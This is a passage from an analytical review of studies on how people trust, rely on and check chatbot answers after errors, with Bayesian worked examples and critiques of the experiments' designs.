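On ordinary items, 70% of the answers were right. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones had scores between 20% and 55%. Someone who accepted every answer with a score above 45% would judge about 91% of items correctly. The control group saw only ordinary items and judged 89% correctly, so it learned to use the scores almost perfectly.

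Another group saw ten ordinary items, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, then 45 ordinary items. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of items correctly. When the researchers compared each participant's bets before and after the five errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Five right answers with very low scores lowered bets less, so people evidently mind overconfidence more than underconfidence.

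The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table groups the items differently from the averages above, so its figures don't match those averages exactly.

| Confident errors | Participants | Estimated change in bet | Average bet up to item 40 | Average bet after item 40 | Correct judgments after item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
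| 3 | 39 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The effect of a single error was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that one error ruins trust, but with only 27 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Participants who saw five errors recovered slowly. In the last 20 items, they judged the answers almost as well as the control group did, but their bets had not risen.

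Some of this caution was reasonable. Only about a quarter of ordinary items had scores above 70%, so participants had seen two or three high scores, all on right answers, before they saw five on wrong answers. If a participant started with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the accuracy of high-scoring answers, they would expect about 92% of them to be right before the errors, 66% just after the errors and 80% at the end. Someone in the control group would expect 96% by the end. The yardstick therefore predicts a lasting difference between the groups.

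The size of the bets is harder to justify. Each bet could win or lose the same amount, so anyone who is more than 50% sure of a decision earns most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents. People who were right 90% of the time and bet 5.3 cents gave up nearly half of the winnings they could have expected. The control group also bet too little, which suggests that dislike of risk explains much of the shortfall and that the errors added to it.

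Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a proxy for trust, but a bet measures how confident participants are in their own judgment of whether the system is right. Someone certain that the system is wrong should also bet the full 10 cents. Some participants may have begun to bet confidently against the system, which could explain why the estimated drop was smaller after nine errors than after five.

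In the 2023 experiment, participants learned after every item whether the simulated system's answer was right, so they discovered every error. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

### Early and late errors

The timing of errors may matter as well as their number. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business describes an experiment by Antino Kim, Mochen Yang and Jingjing Zhang in which participants used an algorithm repeatedly. After an early error, their trust never fully recovered to the level of people who had seen no error. If the error came after a run of successes, participants treated it as a fluke, and their trust and reliance did not fall significantly. Giving people more control over how they used the algorithm's results reduced the damage from early errors.

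Much of this pattern matches the yardstick. If the first answer is wrong, a Beta(9, 1) belief falls from 90% to 82%, a drop of eight points. Ten right answers raise the same belief to 95%, and an error then lowers it to 90%, a drop of five. A late error should therefore cause a smaller immediate drop in trust than an early one. Trust should not recover completely, because someone who has seen an error has seen a worse record than someone who hasn't, but after 50 answers a single error should leave trust less than two points lower than if there had been none.

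Someone who saw an error and then ten right answers has the same tally as someone who saw ten right answers and then an error, so both should end up expecting 90% accuracy. If the person who saw the error first still trusts the algorithm less, they are overreacting by giving too much weight to their first impression. If the algorithm might be changing, recent answers deserve more weight, so a late error should worry people more than an early one. A study of early errors should therefore compare people who saw the same number of errors in a different order, both with each other and with people who saw none.

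The Kelley account connects the findings to Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in February 2023, when Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value in one day after an error in an advertisement. The drop reflects the reaction of investors, many of whom had probably never used Bard. It is weak evidence of whether users trusted Bard less or stopped using it.

### Conversations with and without feedback

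*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody tells people that the advice was wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

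The chatbot in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false statements. Participants knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful), depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

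In Experiment 1, the researchers told the 123 participants the correct answer after each conversation. The 128 participants in Experiment 2 received no feedback. In both, the final question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, and the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. In Experiment 3, which had 420 participants, the researchers assigned feedback at random. The final question was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. All participants in these three experiments were undergraduates at one American university.

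The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer on the final question. For Experiment 3, it covers the 203 participants who held conversations.

| Experiment | Participant's starting position | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
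| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied more on advisers with better records. The difference in reliance between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was statistically significant in Experiments 1 and 3, but the smaller difference between the mixed and unhelpful advisers was not. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on reliance. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3, which seems to favour the unhelpful adviser, could easily have arisen by chance.

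The rest of the participants in Experiment 3 saw only a recommendation, not a conversation. With feedback, 25% of them adopted a helpful source's answer and 6% adopted an unhelpful source's answer. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can evidently learn from a source's track record without a conversation, as long as someone tells them what that record is.

### Was the remaining reliance excessive?

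After an adviser had just been wrong four times in a row, 61% of participants still sided with it. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were very unsure of their own answers.

The yardstick is more forgiving of these people than the raw figure suggests. Four errors take a Beta(9, 1) belief to 9/14, or 64%. The participants' average confidence in their own answer was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 0 means a coin toss and 100 means certainty, this amounts to a 60% chance of being right. If the adviser's errors and the participant's are independent, the two chances can be combined by multiplying odds:

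odds that the adviser is right = (0.64 / 0.36) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 1.2

The adviser's answer is then about 54% likely to be right, so siding with it is defensible. Someone whose 90% expectation rested on only one answer's worth of experience should have dropped to 18% and rejected the advice. So the 61% are clearly unreasonable only if they had no good grounds for trusting chatbots already, and many students may have had such grounds because they have used one for years.

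In Experiment 3, deference is harder to justify from participants' stated confidence. They had an average confidence of 95 in a correct answer, which amounts to a 97.5% chance of being right. If they began with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the adviser's accuracy, its four correct answers would raise their estimate to 93%. The adviser's contrary answer would then have only a 25% chance of being right, yet 67% of participants adopted it. However, the experiment was designed so that two of their four earlier answers were wrong, although they had felt sure of them, and the feedback told them so. Someone who has learned that their confident answers are right only half the time, and that the adviser has made no mistakes, has good reason to defer.

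Feedback therefore made people less likely to accept a false answer from a bad adviser but more likely to accept a good adviser's rare error, because their reliance depended on the adviser's record. It did not make them better at spotting the false answer itself. In a simple average over the two kinds of adviser, participants accepted the false answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it.

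### Rejecting an answer without doubting the adviser

Participants without feedback noticed some errors. When an adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they gave in 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful (81% and 48% in Experiment 3). Yet people who had rejected some of the unhelpful adviser's false claims were as ready to follow it on the final question as people with a helpful adviser were to follow theirs.

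Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. By the yardstick, a suspected error should lower trust less than a confirmed one. If a person with a Beta(9, 1) belief, which has a mean of 90%, is 60% sure that an answer was wrong, their trust should fall to about 85%, compared with 82% after a confirmed error. Four such suspicions should still lower it to 76%, so uncertainty can explain a smaller drop in trust but not the lack of any drop.

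The design of the experiment may also have stopped people from learning, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately balanced the first four conversations so that every adviser agreed with the participant in two and disagreed in two, always on questions where the participant felt confident. The helpful adviser agreed when the participant was right and disagreed when the participant was wrong, and the unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Without feedback, participants could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments.

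Outside the laboratory, people are usually right more often than wrong about things they feel sure of, so they can tell to some extent that a chatbot is unreliable when it keeps contradicting them. The questions in these experiments were unusually tricky, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The finding that people need feedback is therefore best supported for subjects on which their confidence is a poor guide, including many that they ask chatbots about.

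### Confidence as protection

Confident people did resist falsehoods better. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its record could not explain the result. Among people who were initially right, the predicted chance of being talked out of their answer was 82% at a confidence of 50 and 60% at a confidence of 90. Among people who were initially wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. True and false claims were almost equally persuasive at a confidence of 50, but true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive at 90.

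This protection has limits. Participants gave only 21% of their answers with confidence of 90 or more, and even at that level, a false argument was predicted to persuade more than half of the people who had been right. In Experiment 3, true claims had an advantage in conversations but not when participants received only a recommendation, so hearing an argument seems to have helped confident people find its weaknesses. Participants who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted better, but those who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly did not.

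### Chatbots compared with human advisers

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people forgive humans more readily than machines. In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and used either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. The 263 people who made the decisions all received feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of the people it advised when its record was helpful and 55% when its record was mixed. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

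The chatbot's errors therefore reduced its persuasiveness more than a human's errors did, consistent with algorithm aversion. But GPT-5 also started out more persuasive. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Even after being wrong half the time, GPT-5 was about as persuasive as a human who had always been right. The comparison favors the chatbot, since the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question and had to defend whichever answer they were assigned.

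All four experiments share further limitations. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and held only five short conversations each, in one session. A chatbot instructed to defend a falsehood also behaves differently from one that makes an unintended error, which might back down when challenged. The models openly abandoned a false position in only 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend one. No product in ordinary use is wrong every time. The mixed adviser is closer to a bad real one, and with feedback, it still persuaded 80% of unsure participants in Experiment 1.

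### What people say about their trust

Participants' questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. In Experiment 1, they rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just followed it. In Experiment 2, participants thought the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, but they had relied on all three equally. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that people had adjusted to the advisers' quality. The ratings came after the final question, so people may have realised what they thought of the adviser only when asked.

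Ryser and colleagues asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust in ChatGPT. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. The researchers conclude that users adjust their trust to the situation rather than lose it altogether. This fits the comments, but about half of the respondents did report some loss of trust.

Two features of the survey make the percentages hard to interpret. Some respondents learned about hallucinations from the survey itself. One wrote that the example made them feel insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me", which is a reaction to information about chatbots in general, not to an error they had discovered. The survey also asked people to recall how their trust had changed, and someone who has become suspicious may remember being more trusting than they were. Asking the same people for a probability before and after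 a known error would avoid both problems.

An unchanged level of trust can also be the right response. Someone who already expected one answer in ten to be wrong learns little from finding that one in ten is wrong. Several respondents described themselves as sceptical from the start. To tell whether the 49% were complacent or well prepared, a researcher would need to know what error rate they had expected.

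### Evidence on leaving the product

There is little direct evidence that people stop using chatbots after discovering errors. None of the experiments above could show this, because participants had to continue to the end. An experiment can improve on this by making the model optional after the first few questions, but someone who declines its help with the next quiz question may still use ChatGPT that evening.

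In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, two people reported cutting back their use of ChatGPT. Others described moving particular tasks elsewhere, such as looking up facts, or continuing more cautiously. The survey was poorly suited to finding people who had stopped using ChatGPT, because its questions were about using it and 79% of respondents used a language model daily or weekly. Five people had never used one, and some of them gave mistrust as a reason, but they could not have quit after discovering an error.

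Overall usage is also weak evidence of what people do after they discover an error. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. Errors have clearly not driven most users away, but the total can grow even while many people leave.

A study of human advisers gives some reason to expect that errors make people less willing to return. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. They were less willing to use the adviser again if the adviser had overlooked an invalid course, even though every final schedule was correct. An AI assistant that visibly caught the mistake gained no trust from doing so. The study measured only whether people said they would return, and the errors were the human adviser's, but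 the result suggests that fixing an error may not undo its effect.

A company's usage logs could show whether users leave, but simply comparing users who discovered more errors with those who discovered fewer would be misleading. Someone who asks a hundred questions a month will encounter more errors than someone who asks five, but is also less likely to quit, for reasons unrelated to errors. In the raw data, people who had discovered more errors might well be the most likely to stay. Logs also rarely record whether a user noticed an error. Some users complain in the chat, but many close the window without saying anything.

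A better test would use errors the company has already identified. The company could notify affected users that an earlier answer was wrong, send the notices in random order over several weeks, and compare users who have received one with users who are still waiting. Every user would eventually get the correction, although errors with serious consequences would need correcting at once. The company could count return visits, factual questions and requests for sources separately, to distinguish people who leave from people who stay but rely on the answers less. It would still need a survey to find out whether those who left had given up on chatbots or moved to a competitor.

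## Judging an answer with partial knowledge of the subject

Most people know something about the subject of their question. A student has attended the course, a patient has read about the disease, and a manager remembers some employment law. These readers can compare an answer with what they know, look for contradictions, test the model on a topic they know well, or check a sample of details against an outside source. Each method catches only some errors, and a reader who doesn't know which ones it misses may trust the answer more than the check justifies.

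### How a novice can assess an expert

Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing apparent experts is more credible. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and has no time to become an expert.

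Much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot establish whether it is true, as opposed to "exoteric" statements, which a novice can check. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

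A chatbot user's position differs from the novice's in two ways. There is usually only one speaker, so the user has to decide whether an answer is good enough, not which of two is better. And a user with partial knowledge can compare some of the answer's claims with their own views, which a novice cannot do at all. Scientists judge colleagues partly in this way, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. The user can do it only for the part of the subject they know, and has to guess about the rest.

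### Which of Goldman's sources work for a language model

Arguments are much less useful for judging a chatbot's answer than a person's. A reader can still check any premises they know about. But Goldman says a novice can also infer expertise from how well someone argues, especially if one side can answer the other's objections and the other side cannot. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign and warns that well-coached witnesses give them too. Nearly all chatbots also reply quickly and smoothly. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten specialists to rate 200 answers from two early chatbots, ChatGPT and YouChat. The answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, but their accuracy varied widely. The specialists put 111 in the top two of five accuracy categories and 38 in the bottom two.

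A reader can recover some of the value of argument by having two models argue opposite sides. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate after such a debate than after questioning a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Agreement between models counts for less than it seems to. Suppose that models X and Y both assert a claim. Goldman's analysis uses Bayes' rule, under which the odds that the claim is true become:

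new odds = old odds × [P(X asserts it if true) / P(X asserts it if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if true) / P(Y agrees with X if false)]

The last ratio measures what Y adds. If Y is as likely to repeat X's wrong answers as its right ones, the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. For example, suppose X and Y are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. X's answer alone is then 80% likely to be right. If the models err independently, Y's agreement raises this to 94%. If Y instead agrees with 90% of X's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 86%.

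Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Researchers can measure much of the dependence between two language models by giving both models the same questions, with known answers, and counting how often the second repeats the first one's errors. The count may well be high, since developers train their models on overlapping text from the web.

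Benchmark results and exam scores are the closest thing a model has to credentials. They show how often the model was right on the test questions. A person's diploma is also evidence of related skills, but that inference may not hold for a model. Evidence of bias is even less useful. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with company funding. A reader might similarly be wary of what a chatbot says about its developer's products. But most factual errors are unrelated to anyone's interests, so looking for bias will rarely identify the wrong answer.

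Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that only an expert could assess when it was made. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right town can see it happen. A person who couldn't have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell whether it now works. Track records also work well for judging models when the user can see the result, as with a repair or a piece of software. They don't work when the user never sees a clear result, as with the dietary advice to people with pancreatic cancer. A record also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and a good record on one task may be weak evidence of how well the model does another.

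### Comparing an answer with what one knows

Partial knowledge exposes an error only if the error conflicts with something the reader knows, and many errors don't. A little knowledge can even make an answer more convincing when the answer consists of true statements about the wrong thing. In Peskoff and Stewart's study, one toxicology question concerned non-anion gap acidosis, a type of excess acid in the blood, and ChatGPT listed the causes of anion gap acidosis instead. A student who had once learned both lists without keeping them apart would recognise the items and might feel reassured. YouChat confused the waltz with the Viennese waltz and described the wrong dance. The patient who feared a pulmonary embolism had a similar problem, since his figure was correct for a group of patients he didn't belong to.

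Specialists can miss errors too. A neuroscientist in the same study rated one answer completely accurate although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. The rest of the answer may have been right, but the rating shows that a reader who recognises the substance can still miss an invented detail.

Looking for contradictions takes less knowledge. A reader can compare one part of an answer with another, or ask the same question twice. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the reader has learned less, because a model can repeat the same error. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 each of 20 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics 100 times. On three questions it was never correct, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option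 every time. On one question about electricity and magnetism, it chose a particular wrong option 87% of the time and never the right one. Someone who asked that question twice would get that wrong answer both times in 76% of cases. Asking again works better when the model's answers vary, as they did on several questions.

### Extrapolating from a topic one knows

The novelist Michael Crichton described a reader who finds a newspaper article on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the next article, on a subject he knows nothing about. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. The idea is based on anecdote rather than research, and it assumes that errors on one subject are a good guide to errors on another. That assumption is plausible for a newspaper whose articles all pass through the same editors,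 but it needs testing for language models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two collections, one of academic and professional exam questions and one of reasoning problems chosen to be hard for language models.

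For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This may be good sense rather than Crichton's amnesia, because two random questions often have little in common. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers trained a program to predict them and used its predictions to choose later questions. People's revisions were regular enough to predict from the text, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and more recent models.

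Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to test how well real models match people's expectations. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched better. When the consequences were serious, the trend reversed. After a short interaction, people would be overconfident about the largest models, and a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give it. Vafa and colleagues calculated these results from predicted beliefs rather than observing people at work, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But an example from the paper shows that the problem doesn't depend on the generation of model.

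One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. The user sees the second model solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and uses it for all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the weaker model is right every time it is used and the stronger one only two thirds of the time, even though the stronger one can answer everything the weaker one can. The user's inference would be sound for a person, because hardly anyone learns multivariable calculus without learning single-variable calculus.

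A test on one subject should change a reader's expectations for another more when a model's accuracy on the first is a better predictor of its accuracy on the second. Suppose a model is either strong on any given subject, with 95% of its answers right, or weak, with 60% right, and the reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. The reader asks five questions on a familiar subject and then turns to an unfamiliar one.

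| Result on the familiar subject | Expected accuracy on that subject | Expected accuracy on the unfamiliar subject, if the two match 90% of the time | Expected accuracy on the unfamiliar subject, if the two match 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Five of five right | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| Three of five right | 62% | 65% | 74% |

Testing a model on what the reader knows is informative if the model's strength there carries over well to what the reader doesn't know. If it barely carries over, the reader would expect 80% accuracy after a perfect result and 74% after a poor one, so neither result is much reason to trust the model or give up on it.

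Real models can be uneven even within one subject. GPT-5.1 answered 11 of the 20 mechanics questions correctly in all 100 trials and another three in none. A student could have seen it answer one of the 11 correctly every time without learning that it always failed those three. Deutsch and Oca submitted the questions as screenshots, so some failures may reflect trouble with diagrams, but students who photograph homework problems also submit images. Overall accuracy was 76% in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism, two subjects that many students take in the same year.

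Readers also don't choose their test topics at random. Someone who tests a model on a popular hobby will probably overrate it, because the training data contain a great deal about that hobby. A specialist who tests it on a narrow research question may underrate it. Peskoff and Stewart found a smaller gap than one might expect. Their specialists rated answers to niche questions only 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than answers to common ones. But the specialists used quite different standards of accuracy, so this is weak evidence.

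### Checking a sample of details

A more direct method is to check some of the answer's details against a reliable source. Suppose that 10% of the details in a long answer are false and the reader picks five at random. Each has a 90% chance of being true, so the chance that all five are true is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

If one detail in ten is false and a reader checks five at random, the reader misses every error 59% of the time. With ten checks the figure is 35%, and it takes 29 to get below 5%. These figures assume the answer is so long that checking a detail doesn't change the proportion of false ones among the rest. In an answer with 20 details, two of them false, five checks miss both errors 55% of the time. It makes no difference whether the false details are scattered or bunched together, because the reader chooses which details to check at random.

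Five successful checks should therefore raise trust only slightly. A reader with the Beta(9, 1) belief used earlier expects 90% of details to be right before the checks and should expect 93% after them.

People rarely pick details to check at random. They tend to check the ones they know something about, because they notice those first and can look them up most easily. This is worse than random checking if, as seems likely, models make fewer errors on familiar facts. Suppose half of the details are familiar to the reader and 2% of those are false, while 18% of the unfamiliar ones are false. The overall share of false details is still 10%, but a reader who checks only familiar details would find about 2%.

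| Five details chosen from | Chance that a checked detail is false | Chance of missing every error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar details only | 2% | 90% |
| All details, at random | 10% | 59% |
| Unfamiliar details only | 18% | 37% |

A reader who checks only familiar details will nearly always find no errors and may then conclude that the whole answer is sound. Many of these checks are also unnecessary because the reader would have noticed a false statement about a familiar fact without looking it up. Unfamiliar details are harder to check, but in this example checking them is still the better use of time if the reader catches more than one in nine of the false ones by looking them up.

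Sampling also cannot expose an omission, because the reader checks only details that the answer includes. The user whom a chatbot told to take aspirin and stay home could have verified every sentence about headaches without discovering what was missing. Sampling also doesn't test whether true details support the conclusion or answer the question.

### Verifying a claim by questioning the model

Zhang and colleagues work out when questioning a model gives a person good grounds for accepting its claim. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier", who can ask for details and check them. The person needs checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing, however the model replies, but doesn't need to understand how the model reached its answer.

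The paper's running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a conflict.

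These checks update a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the greatest chance that a false claim would have had of passing it. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at or below *δ*, even if the model adapts its replies to deceive.

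The guarantee can require many checks. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, each random check passes 95% of the time, and the organiser needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements would be quicker. Random questioning can show with few checks that an answer contains many errors, but it is a poor way to establish that an answer contains none.

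Partial checking works much better when a single error makes many of the possible checks fail. For example, a quick random test of whether someone has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers) correctly exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong result may be as high as 6.2%. Five quick tests, which together take the same effort as redoing the multiplication, lower that maximum risk to 3.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. When the researchers halved the assumed burden of the full multiplication, it also met their targets.

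Most people instead ask a chatbot about whatever looks suspicious, and the reply prompts their next question. This can be an efficient way to find errors, but it carries no automatic guarantee, because the model's replies influence what the person checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing random questions with questions about suspicious details. If 10% of an answer's details are false and half of the questions are random, five questions have at least a 23% chance of exposing an error, compared with 41% if all five are random. The questions about suspicious details may find many more errors, but this isn't guaranteed. A request for clarification counts as evidence only if the person checks the reply against information that didn't come from the model.

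The theory also allows for mistakes in checking, which matter especially for people with partial knowledge. If a reader does only 80% of checks correctly and accepts the detail in the rest, five random checks miss every error 66% of the time instead of 59%. Readers can also reject details that are true. A reader who does this for 5% of true details would reject 23% of flawless answers after five checks, and more checks would raise that share.

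The paper tested the idea on two sets of very difficult questions, with a second language model as the verifier and no human participants. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Who detects errors

Studies of real readers have produced very different detection rates. The engineering students whom Deutsch and Oca surveyed did well. All 38 were taking or had taken mechanics or electricity and magnetism, and the researchers told them not to use AI. Each judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice problems, two right and two wrong. They accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. (One sentence in the paper's results describes the pattern the other way round, but its discussion has it correctly.)

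How useful this level of skill is depends on how accurate the model is. If rejecting a correct solution is as bad as accepting a wrong one, these students would do better to accept every solution from a model that is right more than 81% of the time, because their false alarms would outnumber the errors they caught. With a model that is right 57% of the time, as GPT-5.1 was on electricity and magnetism, their judgment would raise the share of correct decisions from 57% to about 85%. Two wrong solutions are too few to treat these rates as typical. Also, a student who can solve a problem can compare their answer with the model's.

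The same study reports that students who used AI more often were less accurate (correlation −0.36), which the researchers describe as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations. But they measured the number of correct judgments out of four, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions, so the frequent users may have been worse mainly at recognising correct work. The correlation with students' confidence in their ability to detect hallucinations was also negative (−0.30), but not statistically significant.

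People with less relevant knowledge did much worse in Huang and Hong's study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (2025). Fifteen people with computing backgrounds judged ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two answers were wrong. Three participants marked as incorrect the answer that people have in rare cases recovered from the disease, and nobody marked as incorrect the answer that tremor is common in Alzheimer's. Tremor is a well-known symptom of Parkinson's disease, so this may be another case in which half-remembered facts made a wrong answer sound right.

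Participants could accept an answer, reject it or say "I'm not sure". In 30 judgments of wrong answers, they accepted 15 times, rejected three times and were unsure 12 times. They accepted 70% of the right answers. According to the paper's introduction, participants identified about 70% of the incorrect answers, but that figure matches the acceptance rate for right ones.

The participants then judged the same answers again with ten Google results beside each one. They took 82 seconds per question instead of 39, and accepted more of both the right answers (77%) and the wrong ones (about 73%). The search results for the tremor question mentioned Parkinson's without explaining the difference. Participants who opened more links rejected more wrong answers, so skimming may partly explain the poor performance. Everyone had also seen the answers before, which may have made them more acceptable.

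Results from programming fall between these two. Deutsch and Oca summarise a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models probably make fewer of the errors that programmers can easily spot.

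People with professional training can still be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions given to one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions had no inserted errors. The errors made the physicians' reasoning worse, but the scores don't measure how often physicians noticed them, because a physician may notice one error in a suggestion and miss another. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

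Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and didn't know the study was about verification. They checked whether answers fitted the question and whether sources were genuine and authoritative. The design of the tools often made this harder, because it was unclear where a statement came from or the answer misrepresented its source. None of those who used Google's Gemini tried its built-in double-check function. The study describes how careful users check answers, but it didn't count how many errors they caught.

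The three groups judged different kinds of material, so their results can't be placed on a single scale from novice to expert. The engineering students judged problems they could solve, the computing students judged medical facts they could only remember or guess, and the physicians judged advice with errors added on purpose. The models and the ways of answering also differed. Knowledge probably explains part of the gap between the two groups of students, but we can't tell how much from these results.

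### Help or false assurance

Partial knowledge can help a person notice more errors and still leave them with more false beliefs, if it also makes them less inclined to check. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. A novice notices five of the errors and looks up half of the remaining answers. Someone with partial knowledge notices ten errors but looks up only a tenth of the remaining answers. If looking up an answer always shows whether it is right, the novice accepts 7.5 errors on average and the better-informed reader accepts nine. The better-informed reader would have to look up at least a quarter of the remaining answers to do as well as the novice.

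Indirect evidence is mixed on whether partial knowledge helps people judge an answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, confident participants resisted falsehoods better, but those who rated their own expertise highly did not. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave 30 university students background reading on eight public controversies, four of which involved chemistry. Half of the students came from chemical or environmental engineering. Those without such training found it hard to reason independently about the technical material and relied on its conclusions. The researchers had checked that all of the reading was true, so the study doesn't show who would have noticed an error. It does suggest one way some training could help, since readers who go straight to the conclusion don't test the details.

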